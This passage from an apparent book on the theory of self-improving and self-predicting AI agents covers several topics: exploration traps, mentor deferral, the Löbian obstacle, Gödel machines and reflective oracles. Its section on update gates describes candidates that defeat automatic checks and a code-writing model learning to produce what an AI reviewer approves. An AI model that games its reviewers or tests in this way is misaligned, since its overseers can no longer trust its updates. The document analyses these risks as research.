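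If the agent opens the left door with probability p, its expected regret after m steps is (1 − p)m in the first world and pm in the second. These add up to m, so no policy does well in both worlds. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of m/2 in each. Yet every policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in both worlds, because the agent's actions make no difference after the first step.

This is not a diagonal argument, because neither world refers to the agent's program. The difficulty is that the agent must act before it has any evidence, and an agent that revised its goals would face the same choice.

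Leike and colleagues therefore assume recoverability when they prove bounds on regret. Recoverability means, roughly, that an agent can switch to the best policy late and still regain most of what it would have had by following that policy from the start. The two doors violate this assumption completely. When the assumption holds and discounting meets some conditions, the regret of Thompson sampling shrinks toward zero as a share of the total number of steps.

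### Trying everything, including the fatal thing

Cohen and colleagues proved that aiming for asymptotic optimality makes traps more dangerous. Their theorem concerns a strongly optimal agent in a world that satisfies the "No Heaven" assumption, which is that the agent's prospects never approach the maximum reward forever. For any event E, with probability 1,

E happens, or E becomes inaccessible.

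"Inaccessible" means the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to bring about E with at least some fixed probability. If E is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself.

The proof first shows that a strongly optimal agent must repeat every computable course of action infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only seven times in such a situation. Another world could be identical except that the eighth try leads to the maximum reward of 1 forever. The agent never makes that try, so it cannot tell the two worlds apart. In the second world it keeps passing up the maximum reward, so it isn't strongly optimal there.

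Some of those courses of action may be dangerous. If each try carries a 1% risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 500 tries is about 0.7%, and it approaches zero as the tries continue. A similar theorem holds for weakly optimal agents if opportunities for destruction come up regularly enough. The first half of the argument is unnecessary for AIQI, because its constant random actions eventually produce any finite sequence of moves that is repeatedly available.

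An agent can be "incapacitated" in the theorem's sense without being harmed. If engineers permanently fenced off every cliff, falling would become inaccessible, and that would satisfy the theorem. Cohen and colleagues accept that being unable to destroy itself is no handicap for a chess program, but they argue that for an advanced agent in the real world it would mean a huge loss of ability. They compare it to a mental hospital taking away patients' pens. That seems right for an agent with broad powers, but the theorem doesn't show that the loss is always serious.

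### Whether traps are pathological

Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes ergodic environments, in which no mistake is permanent. Cohen and colleagues object that this assumption rules out danger. Other simplifying assumptions often cause only small errors when they are false, but an algorithm that relies on every mistake being reversible may fail catastrophically when one is not.

Their objection is convincing, because ordinary life is full of irreversible actions. A robot can fall down stairs that nobody designed with its program in mind. The worlds that force the agent to keep exploring are much stranger. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and he worried that he might be missing a great opportunity. An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep testing such ideas, because in some computable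 world the next jump succeeds.

The demand for optimality in *every* computable world is therefore unreasonable. An agent can instead maximise expected reward according to its own beliefs, as AIXI does. Cohen and colleagues consider it sensible for such an agent to stop exploring when the risk no longer seems worthwhile, but its safety then depends on its prior.

### Mentors and known-safe actions

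A cautious agent could take only actions that it can probably undo. If it could stay outside, it would open neither of the two doors, avoiding the trap but also missing the good door. To do better, it needs information from someone who already knows something about the doors.

Cohen and colleagues describe a result by Vanessa Kosoy in which a mentor supplies that information. The agent takes an action in a state only if it has already seen the mentor take it there. If the environment has finitely many states, all visible, and the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action, the agent's total regret stays finite. This method does not extend to environments where the same state may never occur twice.

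For those, Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee. Most of the time it takes the action that looks best by its own beliefs. When it expects to learn enough from watching the mentor, it is likely to let the mentor choose instead. They proved that, if Mentee's horizon is bounded and the mentor's policy is among those it considers possible,

- the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero;
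- in the long run, its prospects are at least as good as they would be if the mentor took over.

They tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself, and it deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The other three learning agents explored until they fell into traps. The test favoured Mentee because the mentor had exactly the knowledge that the agents lacked.

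A mentor could also let the agent explore by itself and veto its dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think this is better when the mentor can recognise every danger in time. But people avoid many dangerous sequences of actions only because they would never think of trying them, and they might not recognise the danger if an agent began one. Mentee avoids this problem while it explores because it then does only what the mentor chooses. When it acts on its own beliefs, it has no such protection and may still enter a trap that it wrongly believes is safe.

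## Agents that must approve their own successors

An agent that rewrites its own program risks a mistake it can never undo, because the code that might have detected it is gone. An obvious precaution is to rewrite only after proving that the new version will serve the agent's goal at least as well as the old one. But if the new version will also act on proofs, the old version has to prove that what the new version proves is true. A theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 severely limits what a formal system can establish about its own proofs.

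### Löb's theorem

Let F be a formal system that contains a modest amount of arithmetic, and let □A be the arithmetical sentence that expresses "F proves A". If F is consistent, it cannot prove □A → A for every sentence A, even though this means only that F's theorems are true.

*Löb's theorem.* If F proves □A → A, then F proves A.

F can therefore vouch for its own proofs of A only if it can prove A anyway. The argument needs three facts about provability:

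- if F proves A, then F proves □A;
- F proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B);
- F proves □A → □□A.

The diagonal lemma gives a sentence S such that F proves S ↔ (□S → A). (If A is 0 = 1, S is the Gödel sentence of F.) Suppose F proves □A → A.

1. F proves S → (□S → A), which is half of the equivalence.
2. By the first two facts, F proves □S → (□□S → □A).
3. By the third fact, □S implies □□S, so F proves □S → □A.
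4. By the supposition, F proves □S → A.
5. This is the right-hand side of the equivalence, so F proves S.
6. By the first fact, F proves □S, and from step 4 it follows that F proves A.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. The sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to Cons(F), so F proves its own consistency only if it proves that 0 = 1.

### The Löbian obstacle

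*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a simple agent that acts on proofs. It has a fallback policy, which might be to do nothing, and a clever but not fully trusted component that suggests better actions. Every suggestion must come with a proof, in some formal system T, that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof, follows the suggestion if the proof is valid, and otherwise uses the fallback.

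Anyone who believes that T proves only truths can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback. Now suppose that the clever component suggests replacing the agent with a successor of the same design. The agent would like to approve the successor by the same reasoning. It can read the successor's code and prove that

if the successor takes action a, then a is the fallback or □(a is at least as good as the fallback).

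To conclude that the successor's actions will be good enough, and not just that T proves they will be, the agent needs T to prove □A → A for every sentence A of the form "a is at least as good as the fallback". By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it proves every such A. The fallback would then have to be the worst policy available, which no sensible agent can count on.

For example, suppose the agent runs a dam and its fallback is to leave the gates as they are. It can prove that its successor will open a gate only if the successor has proved that doing so is safe, but it can't infer from this that opening the gate will be safe. If the agent could work out everything the successor would do, it could prove for itself that each action is safe, but a successor is usually built to handle situations that the agent has not yet analysed.

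Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in a draft paper. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, announced the draft in *New Research Page and Two New Articles* (2013). Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were studying what they called tiling agents, which approve successors much like themselves, with similar goals, so that the generations repeat like tiles.

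The argument holds the proof system fixed rather than the goal, and the obstacle has little to do with which goal the agent pursues. An agent that did not care what its successors achieved would need no proof about them. But an agent that expected its goals to change, and wanted its successors to act well by their later standards, would have to trust their proofs just as a fixed-goal agent would.

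### Trusting a weaker successor

The simplest remedy in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper is to have each agent trust only successors that use a weaker theory. T₀ is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. T₁ adds to T₀ the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same principle about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. The agent that uses T₀ cannot approve a successor by this argument, so the series ends after seven rewrites.

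Each successor uses a system lower in the sequence than its predecessor's, so the agents eventually reach the bottom, whereas the mechanist who kept adding Gödel sentences to a machine moved up a similar sequence that has no top. A designer could allow many more rewrites by starting with T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, since a program can list that system's axioms almost as easily as those of T₇. Starting from a transfinite stage would let the agent put off choosing the number of rewrites, but the number would still be finite, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

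The agent also loses little mathematical ability at each step. T₇ can prove that T₆ is consistent, which T₆ itself cannot do, but few practical decisions depend on that proof. Still, it is strange for an agent to become less able to judge its successors each time it improves, and Fallenstein and Soares do not find the remedy satisfactory.

They prefer an infinite sequence of systems that Benja Fallenstein constructed in 2013. All of these systems prove only truths, and each can prove that the next one's theorems are true, so the agent can go on rewriting itself forever. But this works only for theorems of the form "for every number n, such-and-such a checkable property holds", which Penrose called P-sentences. That is enough for a goal such as never destroying the world, at least in a computable environment, because the agent can express it as "for every n, the world still exists after n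 steps". It is not enough for a goal such as getting some task done eventually.

The method also works for maximising total reward, if later rewards count for less at a known rate. After any number of steps, the agent can calculate the most that the remaining steps could add, so it can restate "this policy earns at least as much as that one" as a claim about every finite stretch of time, which has the required form.

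### The button that nobody presses

An agent that trusted its successors completely would have a different problem. Suppose its goal is for somebody to press a certain button at some point. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, which leaves it in the same position at the next step. It reasons as follows: "If I do nothing now, at the next step I will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Either way it gets pressed, so I may as well do nothing." The same reasoning applies at every later step, so nobody ever presses the button.

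Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox. If T could prove that everything T proves is true, the agent could formalize the reasoning for delay, but T would also be inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. An agent that uses ZFC cannot prove that delay is acceptable, so it presses the button by default. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the Löbian obstacle as the way the paradox is resolved in ZFC, and they warn that any method of removing the obstacle must not reintroduce the paradox.

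The form of the goal does matter here, because the paradox arises only when the goal has no deadline and gives the agent no reason to press the button sooner. If the button had to be pressed within 1,000 steps, the agent at the last step could not leave it to a successor. If an earlier press were worth slightly more than a later one, every delay would reduce the value of the outcome.

### Asking for less than full trust

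An agent could also require only a weaker proof, that its successor will either take only actions the successor has proved to be good or hand over to another agent bound by the same rule. This is a claim about the successor's code, and the agent can prove it in T without proving that T is sound. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes a related approach for self-modifying software, in which every modification must come with a proof so that people can establish properties of the whole system.

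With this weaker rule, the designers have to trust T themselves, much as mathematicians trust the logic of Lean. The agent also cannot move to a different proof system, because it cannot tell a sound one from an unsound one. The rule suits prohibitions better than tasks. An agent whose task is to press a button could keep handing the task to successors that obey the rule, and none of them would ever have to press the button.

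Limiting the length of proofs also helps. Suppose that a successor acts only on proofs of at most k symbols, and write □ₖA for "T proves A in at most k symbols". For any particular k, T proves □ₖA → A for every sentence A, because there are only finitely many proofs to check. If one of them proves A, then T proves A and therefore □ₖA → A. If none does, T proves that □ₖA is false by checking each one, and the implication follows. Such a search would take far more than k steps, so an agent that relied on it could approve only successors with much lower limits than its own. Definitions of truth for sentences of limited complexity, like those in Artemov's selector proof, make the argument much shorter. With bounded proofs, the obstacle is therefore the length of the proof the agent needs rather than an absolute bar.

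Most real agents do not wait for proof. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that he did not prove that such agents would approve successors like themselves, and sketches some basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory. In this theory, an agent follows the policy that looked best before it had learned anything. Logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, also gives a reasoner a kind of trust in its later self.

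Using probabilities does not automatically remove the danger of too much trust, however. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a system that used them to get round the Löbian obstacle, but Fallenstein and Soares report that it was subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems.

### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

The best-known design for an agent that must prove a rewrite of itself is beneficial before making it predates discussion of the obstacle. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts. One is an ordinary problem solver, such as a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, that interacts with the environment. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial code, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function, such as expected total reward over the machine's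 remaining life. The axioms also account for the resources used in computing, including those used by the proof search.

The searcher looks for new code together with a proof that immediately switching to it has higher utility than leaving the program as it is. Jürgen Schmidhuber calls the statement to be proved a target theorem. When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine switches to the new code. That code may replace anything, including the proof searcher and the rule about target theorems, whereas AIXItl, Hutter's proof-based agent, cannot replace its proof search.

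Schmidhuber proved that every such rewrite is globally optimal, in a limited sense. If the machine keeps its current program, it can go on searching and may find a better rewrite later. The utility of keeping the program includes that possibility, so a rewrite with higher utility is also better than waiting for another one, given the machine's axioms, resources and search method.

Schmidhuber concedes that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful, including, if its time and memory are limited, those whose proofs are too long for it to find. He also concedes that Gödel's theorem puts some truths beyond the reach of its axioms, and that one can construct environments and utility functions for which it never proves a target theorem. "These restrictions should not worry us", he writes, because people cannot do much either when no proof exists. That answer is unconvincing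 for practical purposes, because engineers routinely improve software without proving that their changes help, usually by trying them out.

Fallenstein and Soares point out that the Gödel machine also runs into the Löbian obstacle. It cannot prove that a new Gödel machine with the same proof system would be consistent, so it has no general reason to trust that machine's later rewrites. It also cannot rule out that its own present proof system is inconsistent. An inconsistent system can prove anything, so the present machine might by luck "prove" that it should adopt the best possible policy, and then adopt it. As long as the machine can't exclude this, it can't prove that a rewrite is strictly better than leaving its program alone.

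The argument seems to leave room for an agent to make modest changes to itself. If the agent could show that a faster version of a subroutine would lead to the same decisions sooner, it could compare the futures with and without the change step by step, without assuming that any later proof was sound. But this would not help with a successor whose decisions the agent could not predict.

### Tests in place of proofs

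In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) keep the idea of a program that rewrites itself but drop the requirement of proof. Their system makes a change and measures the result. They consider it impossible in practice to prove that a change to an AI system will help. For instance, a new testing tool may look like an obvious improvement to a coding agent but confuse it if its underlying model learned to work with a different set-up.

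It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model that never changes and some Python code that tells the model how to work. At first the agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The system then repeats the following steps 80 times:

1. Choose an agent from the archive of all the usable agents so far. Agents with high scores and few descendants are more likely to be chosen, but every agent has some chance.
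2. Have that agent study the records of its own attempts at benchmark tasks, propose a new feature and add the feature to its own code.
3. Test the resulting agent on coding tasks, beginning with ten and going on to more if it does well.
4. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues keep the weaker agents because a change that does not help at first may make a later improvement possible. On SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix problems in existing Python projects, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included better editing tools and ways for the agents to review their own work. Two simpler systems did less well, one in which the original agent made all the changes and one in which each agent built only on the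 latest version.

Later systems have scored much higher. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent more to compare when it edits itself, such as its own attempts at two different tasks, or another agent's attempt at a task it failed. This raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing the model. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 96.9% with the same evolved code. The underlying models differ too much for a direct comparison with the 2025 scores, but these gains are hard to reconcile with the idea that an agent must prove its rewrites beneficial before it can make good ones.

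The Löbian obstacle does not arise in the Darwin Gödel Machine, because no agent has to certify the judgement of its descendants. A separate program, which the agents cannot modify, runs the tests and manages the archive. The system relies instead on the assumption that an agent with a higher benchmark score is also better at improving itself. That is plausible, since the benchmarks and self-improvement both involve coding, but a finite set of tests can miss cases that a proof would cover.

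### Good if rejected, bad if accepted

Tests and proofs can both be used to decide automatically whether to accept an update. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether any automatic check could make this decision perfectly. They call such a check a gate, meaning any program that always finishes with a verdict, such as a set of tests, a reward model or an AI reviewer.

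For simplicity, each program p in the proof has a score J(p), which is 1 if p eventually stops and outputs 1 when run on input 0, and 0 otherwise. A program q is an improvement on p if J(q) > J(p). The gate V receives p and q and either accepts or rejects q as a replacement for p. It is *sound* if it accepts only improvements, and *complete* if it accepts every improvement.

*Theorem.* No gate that always halts is both sound and complete.

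*Proof.* Let p be a program that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a program q that can refer to its own code and does the following on input 0:

1. Run V on p and q.
2. If V accepts q, output 0.
3. If V rejects q, output 1.

Since V always halts, q does too. If V accepts q, then J(q) = 0, so q is not an improvement and V is not sound. If V rejects q, then J(q) = 1, so V has rejected an improvement and is not complete.

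The same proof works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, such as expected reward in an environment, provided that some program scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that for a fixed p the theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can certify the behaviour of arbitrary agents. Their proof also explicitly constructs the candidate that causes the problem.

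A gate cannot avoid the problem by choosing among proposals instead of judging every one. Suppose it receives the code of a program that generates proposals, and only has to return one improvement if the list contains any. Take a generator that proposes a program q first and then proposes p over and over. Let q run the gate on this generator and output 0 if the gate picks q, and 1 otherwise. If the gate picks q, then q is no better than p. If it does not, then q is the only improvement on the list and the gate has failed to return it.

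A gate can easily satisfy either half of the guarantee alone, since it is sound if it rejects everything and complete if it accepts everything. For safety, soundness is usually the half that matters, and a sound gate loses little by rejecting q, the candidate in the proof. When rejected, q only outputs 1, and the gate can still accept a program that outputs 1 without consulting the gate.

A Gödel machine with true axioms is a sound gate, since it accepts only updates that come with a proof. Moser and colleagues show that any such gate misses infinitely many improvements. A program can list all the updates for which a proof exists, but no program can list all the improvements. Some improvements replace a program that runs forever, so a full list would reveal which programs never output 1. Running programs reveals which ones do output 1, so combining the list with these runs would decide the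 halting problem, which no program can do. The gate therefore sometimes misses an improvement, even one that does not refer to itself, because it cannot prove that the current program is useless.

### Coin tosses, secrecy and human reviewers

A gate that tosses coins cannot provide the guarantee either. Suppose its verdict must be right with probability at least 2/3 for every p and q. If the gate halts whatever the coins show, it can use only finitely many sequences of tosses for any given p and q. A deterministic program could go through all of them, compute the exact probability of acceptance, and accept if that probability is at least 1/2. This program would be a perfect gate, which the theorem rules out. So no such coin-tossing gate can keep its chance of error to 1/3 or less in every case, and the same holds for any other limit below 1/2.

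A candidate can defeat a coin-tossing gate without predicting the tosses. It calculates the probability that the gate will accept it, then outputs 0 if that probability is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. The gate is then wrong about this candidate at least half the time. Coin tosses can still prevent certain failure, just as they saved half the reward in the left-right environment.

Hiding the gate's code stops other people from building the candidate, although the candidate still exists as a mathematical object. Moser and colleagues describe secrecy as a defence against a particular attacker. Secrecy may also become less effective over time, since whoever proposes updates can learn from past verdicts what the gate tends to accept. This is a realistic concern for automated research systems in which one AI model writes code and another reviews it, because the first model can learn, without seeing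 the reviewer's code, to write what the reviewer tends to approve. But it would then be exploiting ordinary errors in the reviewer's judgement, which better reviewing can reduce, rather than the kind of error the theorem describes.

The theorem does not apply to a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a program that always halts with a verdict. The reason that matters in practice is that no proposed update contains a working copy of its human reviewer.

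### What budgets restore

The guarantees hold again when the number of proposals and the time for generating and running each one are limited. Let J_T(p) be 1 if p outputs 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the gate considers at most B proposals and allows a fixed number of steps for generating each one. It can then run the current program and every proposal for T steps and return the first proposal with a higher J_T than the current program. Any program it returns is better by this measure, and it always returns one if a better proposal is generated in time.

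As in the halting problem with a deadline, the self-referring candidate is now harmless. The gate runs many programs for T steps each, so a candidate that runs the gate cannot finish within its own T steps. It scores 0, and the gate correctly rejects it. The gate can also calculate different limits for each case, provided it fixes them in advance.

For an agent that interacts with an environment, a limit on the number of steps is not enough, so Moser and colleagues also assume finitely many actions and observations, limited computing time for the agent at each step, and probabilities and rewards that are all computable fractions. If the rewards could be arbitrary computable real numbers, the gate would have the same problem with ties as AIXI, and it could accept an update only when the update was better by some minimum margin.

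### A rising score and a falling one

These guarantees concern the measured score J_T and not the true score J. Moser and colleagues show how far the two can come apart when an agent goes through many updates. Suppose there are several tasks, and that the true score is the number of tasks a program eventually solves. The measured score counts only those that it solves within T steps. Each update in their example makes one slow solution fast and gives up on another task altogether. With six tasks, the series looks like this:

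| Program | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After 1 update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After 2 updates | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After 3 updates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In general, with 2k tasks, the measured score rises from 0 to k over k updates while the true score falls from 2k to k. A gate that is sound and complete for the measured score accepts every update. None of the programs refers to itself or to the gate, and nobody is trying to defeat the gate, so defences against the diagonal candidate do not help.

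The example describes a real loss only if the goal gives late answers some value, in which case the agent has lost half of its abilities. If late answers are worthless, the measured score is the right one and every update is an improvement. The designer can detect such a loss by occasionally testing with a longer time limit, so that slow solutions count again. Moser and colleagues recommend these checks but leave open how quickly the scores under the two time limits could diverge if the system that proposes updates adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

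The example proves that drift is possible but doesn't show that it is common. The self-improving coding agents offer some evidence about one form of drift, in which an agent becomes good only at its own benchmark. Zhang and colleagues found that the features their agents added also helped with other models and on other benchmarks, and Liu and colleagues report the same of theirs, so those agents had learned something more general than how to pass one set of tests. But benchmarks cannot detect the loss of an ability that none of them measures.

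## Agents that must predict themselves and one another

In matching pennies, two players each secretly choose heads or tails. The matcher wins the round if the choices are the same, and the opponent wins if they differ. If the matcher follows a deterministic program that the opponent can run, the opponent can compute the matcher's next choice, pick the other side and win every round. A matcher who tosses a fair coin instead wins half the rounds on average, however much the opponent knows about the program. The coin has to be fair, because if it lands heads 60% of the time, an opponent who always picks tails wins 60% of the rounds.

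So far this is the left-right environment with a player in place of the environment. But the opponent also has to choose, and the matcher may be able to run the opponent's program. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers two deterministic programs that have unlimited computing time and each other's code. Suppose each could predict the other correctly. If the matcher picks heads, the opponent predicts this and picks tails, but then the matcher would have predicted that and picked tails too. Every other pair of choices leads to a similar contradiction. If each program tries to predict the other by running it, neither ever finishes. A device that solves the halting problem would not help, because it predicts only ordinary programs, not programs that consult the device.

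The usual answer in game theory is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, possibly random, in which no player could do better by changing only their own. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to toss fair coins. The definition of an equilibrium does not explain how players who start out not knowing each other's strategies would come to play one.

### The grain-of-truth problem

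In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game endlessly and see each other's moves. Each player starts with a probability for every strategy the others might be using, updates these probabilities by Bayes's rule, and always plays the best reply to its current beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if each player initially gives some probability to the strategies the others actually use, which they called a grain of truth, play eventually comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by switching strategy. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, find this surprising because a Bayesian player never needs to randomise, yet the equilibrium may consist of random strategies.

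Some small classes of strategies meet the condition. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each strategy in the class cooperates until some step t, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The class also includes a strategy that never defects first. A player who expects to meet one of these strategies should cooperate until the other seems likely enough to defect soon, and then defect forever, which is itself a strategy in the class. If tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added, the class no longer meets the condition. The best reply might then be, for instance, to defect first and later return to cooperation, and no strategy in the enlarged class does that.

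A diagonal argument shows that if a player gives some weight to every computable strategy its opponent might use, its best reply is not computable. Suppose a matcher in repeated matching pennies has such beliefs and plays a computable strategy, b. An opponent can then use a computable strategy that runs b and picks the side b is less likely to choose. Against this opponent, the matcher learns to predict the choices with near certainty, so a best reply would win almost every round, but b wins at most about half. Since b could be any computable strategy, no computable strategy is a best reply. This is Putnam's proof with moves in place of digits. AIXI has the same limitation, because its hypotheses do not in general include an environment that contains another AIXI.

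Two other results made a general solution look unlikely. John Nachbar proved that, in games like matching pennies, no class of strategies can meet all of these conditions:

- the players learn to predict each other;
- simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping the names of the actions, never lead outside the class;
- for every random strategy in the class there is a deterministic one whose moves it always makes with at least some fixed probability;
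- every player always has a nearly best reply in the class.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young studied games whose payoffs are shifted slightly at random. A rational player randomises only if two actions have exactly the same expected payoff, and random shifts drawn from a continuous range almost never leave an exact tie, so the players do not randomise. If they learned to predict each other, one would exploit the other's predictable moves, so they never settle into equilibrium.

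### An oracle that sometimes tosses a coin

In the theory of computing, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program could not settle by itself. Fallenstein and colleagues designed a reflective oracle, which answers questions of the form "Does program M output 1 with probability greater than p?" M may toss coins, and it may consult the same oracle. If M always finishes with a 0 or a 1, the rules are as follows:

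- if the probability is above p, the oracle answers yes;
- if the probability is below p, it answers no;
- if the probability is exactly p, it may answer either way, at random.

The third rule protects the oracle from diagonal arguments. Let M be the program that queries the oracle about whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

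- If q were below 1/2, M would output 1 more than half the time. The oracle would have to answer yes every time, which makes q = 1.
- If q were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no every time, which makes q = 0.
- If q = 1/2, M outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle is free to toss a coin.

Only q = 1/2 is consistent, so a construction that would refute any deterministic predictor only determines the probabilities of this one. Fallenstein and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to prove that a reflective oracle exists, much as John Nash did to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium.

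An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions without simulating anyone. Let u₁ and u₀ be its expected payoffs from heads and tails, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program E that outputs 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2,

asks whether this probability is above 1/2, and picks heads if the answer is yes. In matching pennies, if the opponent picks heads with probability s, the matcher's payoffs are s and 1 − s, so E outputs 1 with probability s. The matcher then picks heads for certain if s is above 1/2 and tails for certain if it is below. An opponent of the same design does the reverse, so the only consistent outcome is that both choose at random with even odds. More generally, such agents play a Nash equilibrium in any one-round game, and for every Nash equilibrium of the game there is a reflective oracle that produces it.

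No program can compute a reflective oracle. If one could, a second program could estimate how likely the oracle was to answer yes about the second program itself, then do the opposite. The second program would use no randomness, so the oracle's answer about it would have to be definite, and it would be wrong. Leike and colleagues proved, however, that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can give provisional answers and revise them so that each one eventually settles. At stage k, the program builds a table of answers to the first k questions and checks it by running the programs in those questions for k steps each. When a table has no consistent extension, the program backtracks.

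### Players who can take each other seriously

With a reflective oracle, Leike and colleagues solved the grain-of-truth problem for a very large class of strategies.

*Theorem.* The class of strategies that a program can carry out with a given reflective oracle contains every computable strategy. It also contains a best reply to the beliefs of any player who gives some weight to every strategy in the class, provided a program can approximate those weights from below.

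The proof must overcome two obstacles that also limited Solomonoff induction and AIXI. First, no program can list exactly the programs that always finish. The oracle avoids this problem by answering questions about a program that may run forever as though it finished with some definite probabilities. Every program on the list then yields a proper strategy, and a player can calculate a mixture of all these strategies by consulting the oracle. Second, ties between actions are hard to recognise, but this does no harm here because the oracle may give either answer when two actions are equally good.

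The theorem is compatible with Nachbar's result because the class fails his third condition. The class contains a diagonal strategy that, at step t, queries the oracle about the tth program on the list and does the opposite of what the answer suggests. Each deterministic strategy in the class differs from this one at some step. Because the diagonal strategy is itself in the class, players can learn to predict it.

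The reply to Foster and Young is less satisfying. Wyeth and colleagues point out that the members of the class can be listed, so the class cannot allow for payoffs altered by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle also has some freedom in how it completes programs that never finish, which can make two actions exactly equal in value. Real players have no oracle to adjust their beliefs until they are indifferent between actions.

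The 2016 paper also stated that Kalai and Lehrer's conclusion follows, but Wyeth and colleagues found that it had not fully proved this. They proved it for repeated games whose rules the players know. In matching pennies, players who care mainly about the next round end up choosing heads and tails with nearly equal probability.

If the players do not know the game, a grain of truth is not enough. Leike and colleagues give an example in which neither player knows that the game is matching pennies, or even that there is an opponent. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other player always picks heads. The matcher wins two rounds out of three but could win every round by always picking heads. The other player wins one in three and could also win them all. If each player's prior is dogmatic about its own routine, neither ever changes.

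Thompson sampling avoids this, because a player who keeps acting on randomly drawn hypotheses eventually tests the dogma. If every player uses it in a computable game, then for any ε above zero, the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of the best reply approaches 1. These strategies can be limit-computable because the oracle can be. Leike gives the proofs in his thesis.

Players can satisfy this guarantee even after they have ruined each other, as is true of asymptotic optimality in general. They also learn to reply well only in situations that occur, so an untested threat may still mislead them. The forum post *Attacking the grain of truth problem using Bayes savage* credits the work with showing that the problem is not inherently unsolvable, but notes that Thompson sampling "necessarily sacrifices many horizons until convergence".

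All the players must also use the same reflective oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues admit is hard to justify. The assumption is substantial because different oracles can select different equilibria. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road do equally well if both keep left or both keep right, and each convention has a suitable oracle. Drivers who consulted different oracles could each reason perfectly and still collide. Requiring a shared oracle therefore assumes some of the coordination that the theory was meant to explain. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that the assumption may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

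### Predicting one's own choice

The agents discussed so far choose their own next action and predict everyone else's. Meulemans and colleagues describe agents that also predict their own actions, along with everything else, because their beliefs are about whole universes that include the agent itself. Reflective oracles again supply the grain of truth, so these agents can consistently predict others who are predicting them.

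An agent of this kind can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose it plays the prisoner's dilemma once against an exact copy of itself. Let mutual cooperation pay each player 3 and mutual defection 1, and let a lone defector get 5 and a lone cooperator 0. If m is the probability that the copy makes the same choice, the agent expects

- 3m from cooperating;
- m + 5(1 − m) from defecting.

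Cooperation is better when m is above 5/7, or about 71%. The agent does not need to be told that the other player resembles it, because its prior favours simple universes. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter program than one with two unrelated agents, since similar agents can share much of their code.

The calculation relies on evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by its effects. It recommends defection, because the agent's choice does not affect the copy's and defection has a higher payoff whatever the copy does. Fallenstein and colleagues built their agents on causal decision theory, so those agents would defect against their copies. Reflective oracles make both kinds of agent possible but do not determine which is more rational.

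### A sentence about its own price

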